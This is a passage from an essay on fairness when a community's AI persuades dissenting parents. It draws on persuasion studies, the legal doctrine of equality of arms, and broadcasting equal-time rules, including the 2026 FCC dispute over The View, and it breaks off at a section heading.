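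Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, quotes an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is real but modest, given that AI can write arguments at almost no cost.

When dissenters can easily ignore the AI, its advantage in argument may make little practical difference. But Kalla's inference depends on that freedom. A chatbot can't compel anyone to listen, but a community could require every family to discuss the common curriculum with the system before enrolling a child. The hundred would then be in the position of Kalla's third group, where one conversation produced the 21-point shift.

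### Repetition, and what lasts

The effect of a single conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their 2025 experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. In the later study with the debaters, they waited five to ten months, by which time the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

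This decay may come too late to help the hundred. If the community votes the week after the conversations, most of the effect may still be there. Ten months later, many of the parents may have returned to their old view, but the common curriculum will still bind them.

The community could also repeat the conversations. Nobody in these studies faced open persuasion every evening for months, so the studies can't show whether the effects would build up, level off or provoke resentment. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) did follow 770 people through a series of conversations. They found that susceptibility mattered a great deal, and they describe long-term evidence as scarce.

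None of these studies measures lasting change in deep values. They cover tuition fees, petitions, charities and conspiracy theories. A mother who wants religious instruction for her son may regard it as part of who she is, and an argument that moves her 13 points on the minimum wage might not move her at all on religious instruction. Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for persuasion studies don't hold the beliefs being tested very strongly, which would make the hundred harder to move than the participants were. But a system that spoke to her every day for years would have opportunities that no experiment has provided.

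The factual part of Premise 1 therefore holds only under some conditions. When people engage with a frontier AI, it is much more persuasive by text than unaided people are. Dissenters have most reason to want a remedy when they cannot easily refuse to engage, when the exchanges are repeated, or when the AI is part of a service they need. For example, if the assistant that promotes the common curriculum also handles bus passes, school meals and medical forms, a parent can't stop using it without giving those up.

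## What courts require: equality of arms

A parent who can't stop using the majority's assistant is like a defendant in a lawsuit. A defendant who ignores the claim will probably lose by default, and one who answers it may face an opponent with far more money and skill. Courts address this with a rule called equality of arms, which requires that each party be able to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. People who want equal AI advocates can cite this rule as a precedent, but it requires less than they might expect.

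### How an adversarial trial works

In an adversarial trial, each side collects its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's. The judge keeps order, listens, and decides at the end.

Suppose the hundred sue the community for refusing to fund a separate school. The community's accountant testifies that the school would cost $600,000 a year. Under questioning, she admits that a third of this is rent, and that the hundred already own a suitable building. The judge might never have discovered this alone, because there was no sign of it in the accountant's report. The hundred had a motive to look for the mistake, and their lawyer knew how to ask about it. A judge who hears only one side may also settle on the first plausible story, and a second advocate gives the judge a reason to wait before deciding.

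To answer an opponent, a party has to know what the opponent said. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda held in 2007 that prosecution and defence must each be able to see and comment on what the other submits. The ruling appears in *Equality of arms*, a digest of Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunal decisions from IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunals' work. legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms* notes that European judges have found a breach where one party never received the other's appeal and so could not respond. An AI that serves the majority and argues with a hundred parents in a hundred private chats would fail this requirement unless the dissenters' advocate could find out what it had told the parents.

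Hearing both sides also matters for a reason unrelated to accuracy. If a judge read the file, reached the right decision, and refused to let the defendant speak, most people would think the judge had wronged her, even though her speech would not have changed the decision. The decision is about her life, and the judge treated her as though her view of it did not matter.

### One witness instead of two

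The usual statement of the test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch company, said its bank had orally agreed to lend it another 1.6 million guilders. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had been at the meeting. Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case. Dombo had dismissed the director before the hearing, but the Dutch judge thought the dismissal was a sham, treated the director as a party, and refused to hear him. The judge did hear the branch manager, who did not count as the bank, and Dombo lost because it could not prove the agreement.

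The European court ruled by five votes to four that the trial had been unfair. It held that in a dispute between private parties, each must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, "under conditions that do not place him at a substantial disadvantage" against the opponent. Judge Martens dissented, joined by Judge Pettiti. He thought neither the Dutch rule nor its use against Dombo made the trial unfair.

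Both sides had lawyers throughout, and a better lawyer could not have enabled the director to testify. The hundred could have the same problem if their advocate cannot read the school budget and the majority's AI can. The case therefore counts against the claim that equal advocates are enough for a fair contest.

The court also refused to compensate Dombo for losing the case. It would not assume that the director's testimony would have won it, since the testimony might only have produced two contradictory statements. Dombo's trial was unfair whether or not the company deserved the money. By the same reasoning, dissenters could complain of an unfair process without showing that a fair one would have left their minds unchanged.

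### Two campaigners against McDonald's

In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered an inequality that was mainly financial. McDonald's had sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet that criticised the company. One was a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week, and the other was an unwaged single parent. McDonald's had specialist barristers and a team from one of the largest law firms in England, at an estimated cost of more than £10 million. The campaigners had no right to legal aid because English law excluded libel cases from it.

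The trial lasted 313 court days, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. Volunteer lawyers drafted the campaigners' first pleadings and occasionally appeared for them. The two campaigners handled everything else themselves, including every hearing on whether the leaflet was true. They proved several of its statements, but after an appeal one still owed £36,000 in damages and the other £40,000.

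The British government argued that the judges had made up for the imbalance. The trial judge had rephrased the campaigners' questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal had done its own research to supplement their arguments. The European court accepted that the judges had done their best. But it held that in a case this complex, neither their help nor the volunteers' was a substitute for "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer", and it found an unacceptable inequality of arms.

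This did not give every libel defendant a right to a lawyer. Whether a party needs legal aid depends on what is at stake, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the party could manage alone. The court contrasted the campaigners with a Mr McVicar, for whom it had found legal aid unnecessary. He was an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks, and he had a specialist solicitor before the trial and on appeal.

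One conversation with the majority's AI about bus timetables might resemble McVicar's case, but months of conversations about budgets, staffing and religious instruction, with a system that can make dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes, are more like the leaflet trial. The results of the three tests would also vary between parents, since one of the hundred may be an accountant and another may struggle to read a balance sheet.

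The court left governments free to choose their remedy. They can pay for lawyers or simplify the procedure so that people need lawyers less. The second option resembles a limit on how fast and how long the majority's AI may write. Britain did little with the ruling at first. Lord Falconer, the minister responsible, told the House of Lords that the government did not intend to extend legal aid generally to defamation, according to Statewatch's *UK: McLibel 2 denied a fair trial*.

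### What the law leaves unequal

Even in the leaflet case, the European Court of Human Rights said a state need not spend public money to achieve "total equality of arms". McDonald's could have kept its whole legal team if the campaigners had had one competent lawyer who knew the case.

The Yugoslavia tribunal said in the Tadić appeal of 1999 that equality of arms is central to a fair trial. Yet in the later Prlić case, which had several defendants, it held that a defendant is not entitled to the same amount of time or number of witnesses as the prosecution. "Basic proportionality" is enough, provided the defence also has adequate time to put its case. Judges who divided the time by arithmetic alone might even be abusing their discretion.

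Praljak, one of the defendants, pointed out that the judges had accepted 101 written statements and transcripts from the prosecution. The tribunal replied that this gave him no right to a similar number, because the prosecution has to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. It also rejected his argument that the prosecution's translation resources were relevant to how much translation he should get. The Rwanda tribunal likewise held that the two sides need not have equal money or staff.

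Under these rulings, equality of arms requires an adequate opportunity for each side and rules out a large gap between them. It does not require the sides to have equal wealth, speaking time, or numbers of lawyers and witnesses. Nor does it require equally skilled lawyers, or give a party with poor evidence the same chance of winning as a party with good evidence. In the terms used earlier, it does not require equal capability, equal reach in hours, or equal influence.

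Premise 2 requires more than that, because the advocates must argue equally well and reach the same people. A community that gave the hundred a merely competent advocate could claim to have met the courts' standard, but it would not have satisfied the argument from equal advocacy.

Criminal defendants often have a right to a lawyer, but civil litigants mostly have to find and pay for their own, so the comparison with AI advocates is wrong to imply that courts generally "give both parties counsel". *Stanford Law's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant* cites an estimate that at least one party has no lawyer in 75 percent of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year.

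The tribunals' rulings favour the dissenters in two other respects. Tadić's lawyers had complained that the authorities in Republika Srpska, the Serb entity in Bosnia, did not cooperate with the defence. The tribunal observed that national courts can control much of what makes a trial fair, whereas it depended on states that it could not compel. A community that runs both AI systems is more like a national court, and can't blame an outsider if one system is worse. In another ruling, the tribunal said that the duty to hear the other side applies to some extent outside the courtroom. UN officials in Kosovo had received the power to change a defendant's release conditions without hearing the prosecution, and the tribunal found that this breached the principle, which protects both sides.

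### Does a lawyer change the result?

If lawyers made no difference to outcomes, equality of arms would matter only for the dignity of the parties. It is hard to tell from ordinary court records whether they do, because people with lawyers tend to have more money and lawyers prefer promising cases. Randomised trials avoid this problem by using a lottery to decide who is offered a lawyer.

Carroll Seron and colleagues did this for poor tenants in New York City's housing court and published the results in 2001. In the group offered a lawyer, the court ordered far fewer tenants out of their homes.

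James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak got a different result in 2012. They studied people in Massachusetts who were awaiting appeal hearings over unemployment benefits. An offer of help from a Harvard student clinic had no detectable effect on whether claimants won, and it slowed their cases. But the officials who run such hearings ask many of the questions themselves, and claimants who got no offer could look for a lawyer elsewhere. The trial measured the effect of one clinic's offer in a procedure that is fairly easy to handle without a lawyer, so it does not show that representation is useless.

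A third trial, which Greiner and Pattanayak ran with Jonathan Hennessy in a Massachusetts court that handled evictions, bears more directly on AI advocates. Tenants got help preparing their papers, and a lottery then decided who would also be offered full representation. Those offered it were much more likely to keep their homes. Help with the documents was evidently a poor substitute for somebody who could negotiate and respond as the case went on.

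Unlike benefits claimants, the dissenters have no official who will ask the questions they forgot. An advocate would therefore probably matter more to them, if it can take part in the exchange. A tool that only writes a parent's opening statement would be closer to the help that didn't save people's homes.

### Why good lawyers may not be enough

In a 1974 article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that better lawyers would only partly close the gap between strong and weak parties. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and large landlords, from "one-shotters", such as an injured driver or a tenant. A landlord who has been through 500 evictions knows how the court works and wrote the lease with that in mind. He can accept losing some cases, and he can settle any that might produce a ruling that hurts him and fight others instead, so over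 the years the rules shift in his favour. The tenant has only one home and can't risk losing it to win a ruling that would help future tenants.

Galanter offered a theory rather than a measurement, but it fits the schools case well. The majority's AI talks to all hundred parents and can learn from the first 20 what will work on the next 80, while each parent has the argument only once. The 900 can also choose which issue to raise first and drop one that is going badly.

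An AI advocate could narrow this gap in a way that a private lawyer usually can't. A single system that represented all hundred dissenters and remembered every exchange would be a repeat player too, but a hundred separate copies that started afresh with each parent would not, even if each argued as well as the majority's system. The advocates' memory may therefore matter as much as their skill, and an examiner who compared the two sides' arguments in only one debate would miss any difference in memory.

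### When litigants bring their own AI

Cheap advocacy has already reached the courts, since anyone can now ask a chatbot to draft a lawsuit. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 percent, and the number of such cases had risen to 41,490, from an average of about 23,000 a year.

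They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit), some of them drafted by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. The same thing seems to be happening in state courts. A Stanford study found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

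These filings do not seem to have made self-represented people more successful. Shah and Levy found that, in cases that ended within 180 days, these litigants still won outright less than 1 percent of the time. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent and dismissals by a judge from 60 to 63 percent, while clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared self-represented litigants' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with their other complaints from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints cited much more law, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, against 53.6 percent of the others. The comparison can't show whether AI made the complaints worse or people with weak cases were more likely to use it. Either way, a document that looks like a lawyer's work is weak evidence that its author had help as good as a lawyer's.

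Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot show that AI caused the rise in filings. The number of people suing without lawyers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Household debts were growing, and people who fall behind on them get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, the year of the largest jump, which left more people to bring their own cases. The response also questions the reliability of AI detectors, which can wrongly flag the work of people who write in a second language.

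Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, though they find the pattern hard to explain without AI. The debt explanation fits their data poorly because it predicts more defendants without lawyers, and the number of those defendants fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896. Almost all of the increase came from people who started lawsuits, which the retreat of federal agencies would explain better, at least for 2025. The detector flagged one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare in legal documents of this kind. But it can only show that people use AI to write complaints, not whether they would have sued anyway.

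The growth was among plaintiffs, which is bad news for the dissenters, who are closer to defendants. They did not start the argument, and they have to respond to whatever the majority's AI brings up. Matthew Brown, a defendant sued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has written about largely representing himself with the help of a network of AI agents that did research, drafted documents and tested his arguments. Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge ruled against him on liability before trial. He might have lost with any lawyer, and a single case is limited evidence of how well AI can help defendants.

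Shah and Levy also warn of an arms race. By mid-2025, cases with a self-represented party produced 38 percent more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days than they had before AI. Cases where both sides had lawyers produced 23 percent more. Judges have to read all this, and their number has barely grown. Similarly, if both school advocates can keep producing arguments without tiring, the parents will have to read them.

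A court can also use AI to help the weaker party without giving anyone an advocate. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles Superior Court plan to test tools that flag errors in eviction cases and refer tenants to legal help, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). A community could similarly have a neutral system check the majority's claims before any parent sees them.

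### The dissenter is also the judge

In a trial, advocates try to convince a judge or jury rather than the opposing party. The campaigners who fought McDonald's lost part of their case but kept their opinion of the company, and they took their complaint to Strasbourg, where they won. If the majority's AI persuades a mother to stop wanting religious instruction for her son, she will no longer want to complain, and nobody will be left to appeal on behalf of the person the safeguard was meant to protect.

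The judge in a trial also has no stake in the result, knows that both advocates are partisan, and has to give reasons that a higher court can check. The judgments in the leaflet case ran to more than 1,100 pages. The English courts had decided that some of its issues were too complicated for a jury. A parent gets no training, writes no reasons, and may have to weigh a comparable mass of claims after work. She also has a child in the school, so she can't be neutral, and it would be odd to ask her to be. (Some AI researchers have proposed debates between two AI systems in front of a separate judge, which would keep this feature of a trial.)

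This difference counts only partly against persuasion. A litigant who loses must obey the ruling even if she still thinks it is wrong, but a parent who finds both advocates unconvincing can keep her opinion. If the parent can also stop listening, she has a kind of control that defendants don't have.

### Evidence and the burden of proof

A judge can exclude evidence that is irrelevant or that a party has no right to use. If the community's lawyer hinted, without evidence, that children at small schools end up friendless, the other side could object, and the judge could tell the lawyer to move on. When the AI makes the same hint to a tired mother, nobody rules on it. Her own advocate can respond only after the hint has had its effect. Rules about evidence are not automatically fair, as Dombo shows, so the community would need rules that both sides could accept.

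Trials also have a rule that the party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This mattered greatly to the two campaigners, because English libel law made them prove that the leaflet was true. An argument between AI advocates has no such rule. A parent who can't decide may fall back on whatever her neighbours already do, which would settle every tie in favour of the common curriculum.

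The community could put the burden of proof on the 900, since they want to bind everybody else. The hundred would then only have to show that the majority had failed to make its case, not that separate schools are better. Placing the burden on the majority would also affect how the community divides the time. The Yugoslavia tribunal allowed prosecutors more time and more witnesses because they carried the burden of proof. A majority could use that reasoning to claim extra hours for its advocate only if it accepted the burden as well.

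### A trial ends

Court cases eventually end, as even the leaflet trial did, and a claimant who loses generally can't bring the same claim against the same person again. The majority's AI, however, can try to persuade the same dissenter again the next day.

Suppose a mother has a capable advocate beside her every evening, and the majority's AI has only a 5 percent chance each evening of persuading her to sign the enrolment form. If the evenings are independent, the chance that she has signed is 64 percent after 20 evenings and 95 percent after 60. Independence is a simplification, since she might grow more stubborn with practice. But even a skilled advocate doesn't remove the problem that, if her signature is final and her refusals are not, the majority can keep trying until it succeeds once.

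The majority could use the same advantage with the whole community. Opinion will fluctuate even when the advocates are perfectly matched, so whoever decides when to hold the vote can wait until opinion favors their side. A court doesn't let one party time the judgment this way.

The community could fix some of this by setting a closing date in advance and making a refusal as final as a signature, at least for that school year. Someone other than the 900 would also need to enforce the date. The Yugoslavia tribunal sometimes both prosecuted and judged people for contempt, and it accepted that it still had to avoid putting the accused at a substantial disadvantage. The 900 would have a similar double role if they wrote the rules of a contest they were also trying to win, and the hundred would have no higher court to appeal to.

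## What equal-time rules did in broadcasting and referendums

Broadcasting is a closer comparison than the courtroom because voters, like the hundred parents, listen to the advocates and then decide for themselves rather than leaving the decision to a judge. Broadcasters have also worked under equal-time rules for decades, so there is a record of what happens when a community tries to provide something like equal reach.

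The United States has had two such rules, which people often confuse because both made stations make room on air for people they had not chosen. The rule on candidates is still in force, but the government abolished the rule on issues in 1987.

### Equal opportunities for candidates

Under Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must give every other candidate for the same office an equal opportunity, whatever the candidate talks about. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) describes an example from 2024. Kamala Harris appeared briefly on the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* while running for president, and the network, NBC, then satisfied the rule by offering time to Donald Trump.

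The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, requires television stations to give a candidate's rivals comparable, but not necessarily identical, time and placement (FCC, 2026). The slot must be one that normally draws a comparable audience, so ten minutes at three in the morning do not make up for ten minutes in the evening. The rule comes close to equal reach, but it does not provide the other kinds of equality. A candidate who speaks badly gets no help, and if the first candidate paid for the time, the rivals must pay too. They must also request the time, normally within a week.

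The equal-time rule would be unworkable if it applied to everything on air. In 1959 the FCC decided that news footage of Chicago's mayor, who was running for re-election, entitled a fringe candidate named Lar Daly to equal time. After that ruling, any report on an incumbent might oblige a station to give airtime to every other candidate in the race. Congress quickly exempted four kinds of programme: newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and live coverage of news events. Each must be "bona fide", or genuine. The Future of Free Speech (2026), in a filing with other civil-liberties groups, credits the news exemption with making the statute workable.

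### The Fairness Doctrine

The Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

Section 315 does not apply to an hour-long broadcast in favour of a new nuclear plant if no candidate appears in it. Under the Fairness Doctrine, the station had to let its audience hear the case against the plant at some point, though it could choose the programme, the speaker and, within reason, the length. No particular opponent had a right to appear, except under special rules about personal attacks and political editorials. The doctrine protected listeners' chance to hear both sides, and protecting that chance is also the better reason for giving each view an equal share of AI advocacy.

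The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969. Broadcasters had argued that it would discourage them from covering controversial issues. The Court thought this speculative but said it could reconsider if the doctrine proved to reduce coverage. By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the doctrine did reduce coverage, relying heavily on broadcasters' own reports, and two years later it stopped enforcing it.

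Broadcasters argued that an hour about a nuclear plant might bring a complaint, a lawyer's bill and an hour of free airtime for the other side, so a station that wanted to avoid trouble would play music instead.

### Did the duty to balance discourage speech?

In 1997, Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa compared radio formats before and after the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine to test whether it had discouraged stations from talking about public affairs. The share of AM stations with an informational format, such as news or talk, rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to more than a quarter by 1995. This is what one would expect if the doctrine had discouraged such programming.

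A count published in 1989 did not show the growth in public-affairs programming on television that broadcasters had argued would follow the repeal.

Neither design can isolate the effect of the doctrine. Hazlett and Sosa had many years of data and a large change, but no group of similar stations that stayed under the old rule. AM stations were losing their music audience to FM at the time and needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute, and Rush Limbaugh's went national in 1988. A format label doesn't show whether a station's listeners heard more than one side. The study is good evidence that talk radio grew after the repeal, but weaker evidence of how much of that growth the repeal caused.

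The television count measured programmes rather than labels, but it came only two years after the repeal. For most of that time, a court challenge was under way and Congress was trying to bring the doctrine back, so a cautious station had reason to wait before changing its programming. In 1984 the FCC had also dropped its guidelines on how much non-entertainment programming television stations should carry, which might explain any decline.

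The two findings may not conflict, because the doctrine's two duties had opposite effects. The duty to cover controversial questions pushed stations towards public affairs, while the duty to balance that coverage made it more expensive. Repeal removed both. Talk radio, which is often one-sided and profitable, would benefit because stations no longer had to balance it, while unprofitable discussion programmes on television would suffer because stations no longer had to cover controversial questions. On this reading, a balance requirement can discourage speech, and a separate requirement to speak can offset that effect.

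The cost that worried broadcasters is much smaller with AI advocates, because a reply from the dissenters' system doesn't displace a programme that would have earned money.

### Forty-two and a half minutes against ten

Ireland has the clearest case of a court enforcing equal time between views. In November 1995 the Irish voted on whether to remove the ban on divorce from their constitution. RTÉ, the public broadcaster, gave the Yes side 42.5 minutes and the No side 10 minutes of uncontested time, in which speakers make their case with no opponent or interviewer present.

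RTÉ favoured divorce unintentionally. It gave broadcasts to political parties, as it did in elections, and every party in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, supported the change. The public was much more divided, and the amendment passed with 50.3 percent of the vote, a margin of about 9,000 votes out of more than 1.6 million.

A week before the vote, the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case for Patricia McKenna, a Green politician who had challenged the government's plan to spend £500,000 of public money on a Yes campaign. The court held that ministers could campaign for divorce, but could not use money from all taxpayers to promote one answer to a question that voters were supposed to settle as equals.

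Opponents of divorce then tried to have the result overturned, arguing that the unlawful advertising had swung it. They failed because they could not show that the advertising had materially affected the outcome. Because the ballot is secret, a court can't identify the people who would have voted No without the advertising, even though it can measure spending and airtime.

Anthony Coughlan, a Dublin academic and veteran referendum campaigner, brought the complaint about airtime. The Broadcasting Complaints Commission rejected it, but he won in the High Court in 1998 and in the Supreme Court in 2000. The judges treated a referendum differently from an election because in a referendum the people themselves make the law. A public broadcaster therefore has to be fair between the two answers, whatever the strength of the parties behind each. RTÉ's practice did have some merit, since a party with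 seats has shown that it has public support. The judges also made clear that RTÉ had no duty to carry such broadcasts at all.

After the No side won its case, RTÉ stopped carrying party broadcasts in referendum campaigns. Both sides lost their airtime, which had been 42.5 minutes for Yes and 10 minutes for No.

Producers also began to apply the judgment's standard to ordinary debates and interviews, which it did not cover, and timed the speakers with stopwatches. Coughlan's complaint was only about uncontested time. Irish regulators have since told broadcasters that fairness need not mean exactly equal time. Timing still appeals to producers because, if they are accused of bias, they can defend a record of minutes more easily than a judgment about quality.

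Equal-time rules work badly when almost nobody will speak for one side. In 2012 Ireland voted on an amendment about children's rights. All the main parties and the large children's charities supported it. Producers had few opponents to call on for the other half of each debate, so the same handful appeared again and again.

Yet 42 percent voted No, a result that fits three explanations. Many people may have had doubts that no organisation expressed, in which case equal time served them well. Equal time may instead have made the No case look stronger than it was. The No vote may also have grown because the Supreme Court ruled, two days before the vote, that the government's information booklet was not impartial.

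### The dispute over *The View*

The American rule for candidates went largely unnoticed for years because the FCC read the exemption for news interviews generously, applying it to *The Tonight Show* and even Howard Stern's radio show. In January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau read the exemption more narrowly, saying in its guidance that it had seen no evidence that any late-night or daytime television talk show then on air would qualify.

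The FCC applies three tests to a news interview programme:

1. The programme is regularly scheduled.
2. The broadcaster or an independent producer controls it.
3. Its makers choose the guests, format and content for their news value, and not to help or harm a candidate.

Most talk shows pass the first two tests easily. The third requires officials to decide why a producer booked a guest. The FCC refused the exemption to *The Tonight Show* in 1960 but granted it to Jay Leno's version in 2006. The new guidance treats the Leno decision as applying only to that programme.

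The first big test was *The View*, an ABC daytime show that mixes entertainment with political interviews and often criticises President Trump. James Talarico, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a Senate seat in Texas, appeared on the show on February 2 for just under ten minutes, according to Fox News (2026). Several ABC stations in Texas later filed notices of his appearance, which allowed his main rival, Jasmine Crockett, to ask for comparable time.

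Crockett and Talarico were both Democrats. In a primary, the equal-time rule protects only candidates for the same nomination, so it could not have given Texans a Republican reply to Talarico. Equal time for candidates therefore does not necessarily produce a balance of views.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, confirmed that month that the agency was investigating *The View*. In March it directed ABC's Houston station to petition for a formal ruling on whether the show was a news interview programme, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies*. ABC thought it already had such a ruling, because the FCC had decided in the show's favour in 2002. ABC's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026) calls the order to seek another unprecedented and beyond the agency's authority. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, points to the Howard Stern decision of 2003,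 in which the FCC told broadcasters they did not need a formal declaration before interviewing candidates.

The FCC answers that an exemption covers a show only as it was when the broadcaster applied. That is reasonable in principle, since a programme can change a lot in 24 years. ABC replies that nothing relevant has changed except the political climate.

ABC also accuses the FCC of selective enforcement. Section 315 covers radio as well, but the January guidance was addressed to television. In July, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026) reported ABC's complaint that the agency had gone after shows it saw as unfriendly to the administration and had left talk radio alone, although candidates often appear there without their opponents. The FCC's spokesperson responded that ABC should concentrate on its public-interest obligations, which does not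 explain why talk radio was treated differently. Terry and Ugland also allege unequal enforcement in their title.

In early July, Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that *The View* had cut its bookings of candidates since February. Cortright (2026), in *‘The View’ Holds Off Interviewing Democrats in Competitive Races*, relayed a report that the show had interviewed no Democrats in competitive races over the same months. The timing does not prove that the FCC's investigation caused the change. But a show that invites no candidates owes nobody equal time, so inviting none is the safest course for a producer who doesn't know what the regulator will decide.

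Stephen Colbert put another Talarico interview on YouTube. He said CBS had told him not to broadcast it on his late-night show, which CBS denies. The interview had more than 9.4 million views on YouTube, according to TV Tech's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. The equal-time rule in Section 315 does not apply to cable channels or the internet.

In mid-July, Sean Hannity's website carried a report titled *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's "The View" Is Not a News Program*. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026) mentions no such ruling in its weekly bulletins for November 9 to 27.

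### The separate case about ABC's licences

A federal judge ruled against the FCC in November, but in a different dispute. In April, shortly after a joke by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered Trump, the FCC ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal years early. Its stated reason was concern about discrimination in the diversity programmes of Disney, which owns ABC. The agency had not used this power in more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

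ABC sued in August, arguing that the review was punishment for its programmes. Its lawyer told the court in October that the network was watching everything it did, with the midterm elections only weeks away (Kunzelman, Noveck and Boone, 2026, *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court*). The government replied that the case belonged before a different court and that ABC had suffered no irreparable harm because its licences were still valid.

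On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses while the case continues. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing unlawful retaliation, and called it "not a close case". She refused to issue a wider order against any future attempt to pressure the network (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The Vermont bulletin says she granted the wider order, but *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) also reports that ABC won only in part. Carr has suggested that the FCC will appeal.

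The decision left open whether *The View* is a news programme and whether Section 315 is constitutional. AliKhan accepted that the FCC may enforce the law, so long as it doesn't do so to punish speech it dislikes.

### Equal silence

Broadcasters can satisfy a rule that requires only equal time by giving neither side any. RTÉ complied with the judgment against it by dropping the broadcasts, and *The View* could avoid equal-time claims by booking no candidates. Similarly, if the community lets its AI argue for the common curriculum only when the dissenters' advocate gets the same hours, officials who find that advocate troublesome can switch off both systems.

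A defender of equal advocacy might welcome that. The complaint was that the hundred faced persuasion they could not answer, and they no longer face it if the majority's AI stops talking. This is a good reply if the only concern is influence on the hundred. But they may also want to win over some of the 900, and they can't do that without being heard. If both sides are silent, the hundred are treated fairly, but the 900 will still outvote them.

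A better remedy is to set a minimum. In American law, a separate section of the Communications Act requires stations to give or sell reasonable amounts of time to candidates for federal office. The Fairness Doctrine's first duty did something similar for issues. The community could promise each side, say, two hours with every household willing to listen, and apply the equal-time rule to anything above that. This would address Estlund's worry that a debate could be perfectly equal and still give each side only two minutes.

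### Equal time for a view with few supporters

Television viewers who see one speaker on each side may conclude that opinion is evenly divided. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many experts took each side of an economic question. Compared with people who saw only these numbers, those who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less difference between questions on which the experts largely agreed and questions on which they were split.

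AI advocates could make this worse. Irish producers knew when they were short of opponents, and regular viewers could notice the same people appearing repeatedly. With AI advocates, there would be no shortage to notice. An AI would argue for abolishing schools as fluently as for small classes, even if only one resident wanted to abolish them, so the audience would lose a clue about how many people hold each view.

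The divorce referendum is the best answer to this objection. If RTÉ had measured support by seats in the Dáil, it could have given opponents of divorce no airtime, yet almost half the voters voted No. Organisations and elected parties can be a poor guide to what people think, particularly when an opinion is unfashionable. Dissenters who have not organised would do badly under any rule that requires proof of support first.

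The number of supporters a view has is also weak evidence about who is right. The community should publish these numbers next to the arguments, though Koehler's result suggests that this would only partly correct the impression.

### Who gets a side

Under an equal-time rule, somebody has to decide who may claim the time. This is easiest under the candidate rule, because election law already defines a candidate. Even so, officials have argued since 1959 about which programmes the rule covers, and they have made different decisions about very similar talk shows.

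Unlike referendum rules, the Fairness Doctrine had no ballot paper to define the issue and its sides. In 1967 the FCC accepted a complaint from a lawyer, John Banzhaf, that cigarette advertisements took one side of a controversial issue, and it required stations that ran them to broadcast warnings about smoking. Critics asked whether car advertisements would now require messages about pollution. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

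Allocating AI advocacy by view has the same difficulty. A referendum avoids it because voters choose between two answers to a single question, but dissenters who disagree with each other then have to share the No side.

Defenders of equal advocacy can say that giving time only to the majority is also a choice, because the community has then decided, without having to give a reason, that no other view qualifies. Formal tests can also limit officials' discretion. For example, any position with the signatures of 20 residents might get an advocate. The number is arbitrary, but everyone would know it in advance, and no official would have to judge whether a view was reasonable or its supporters sincere. The third test in the FCC's guidance shows the risk of relying on such judgments, because it makes a producer's rights depend on a regulator's opinion of the producer's motives.

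### When the referee has a side

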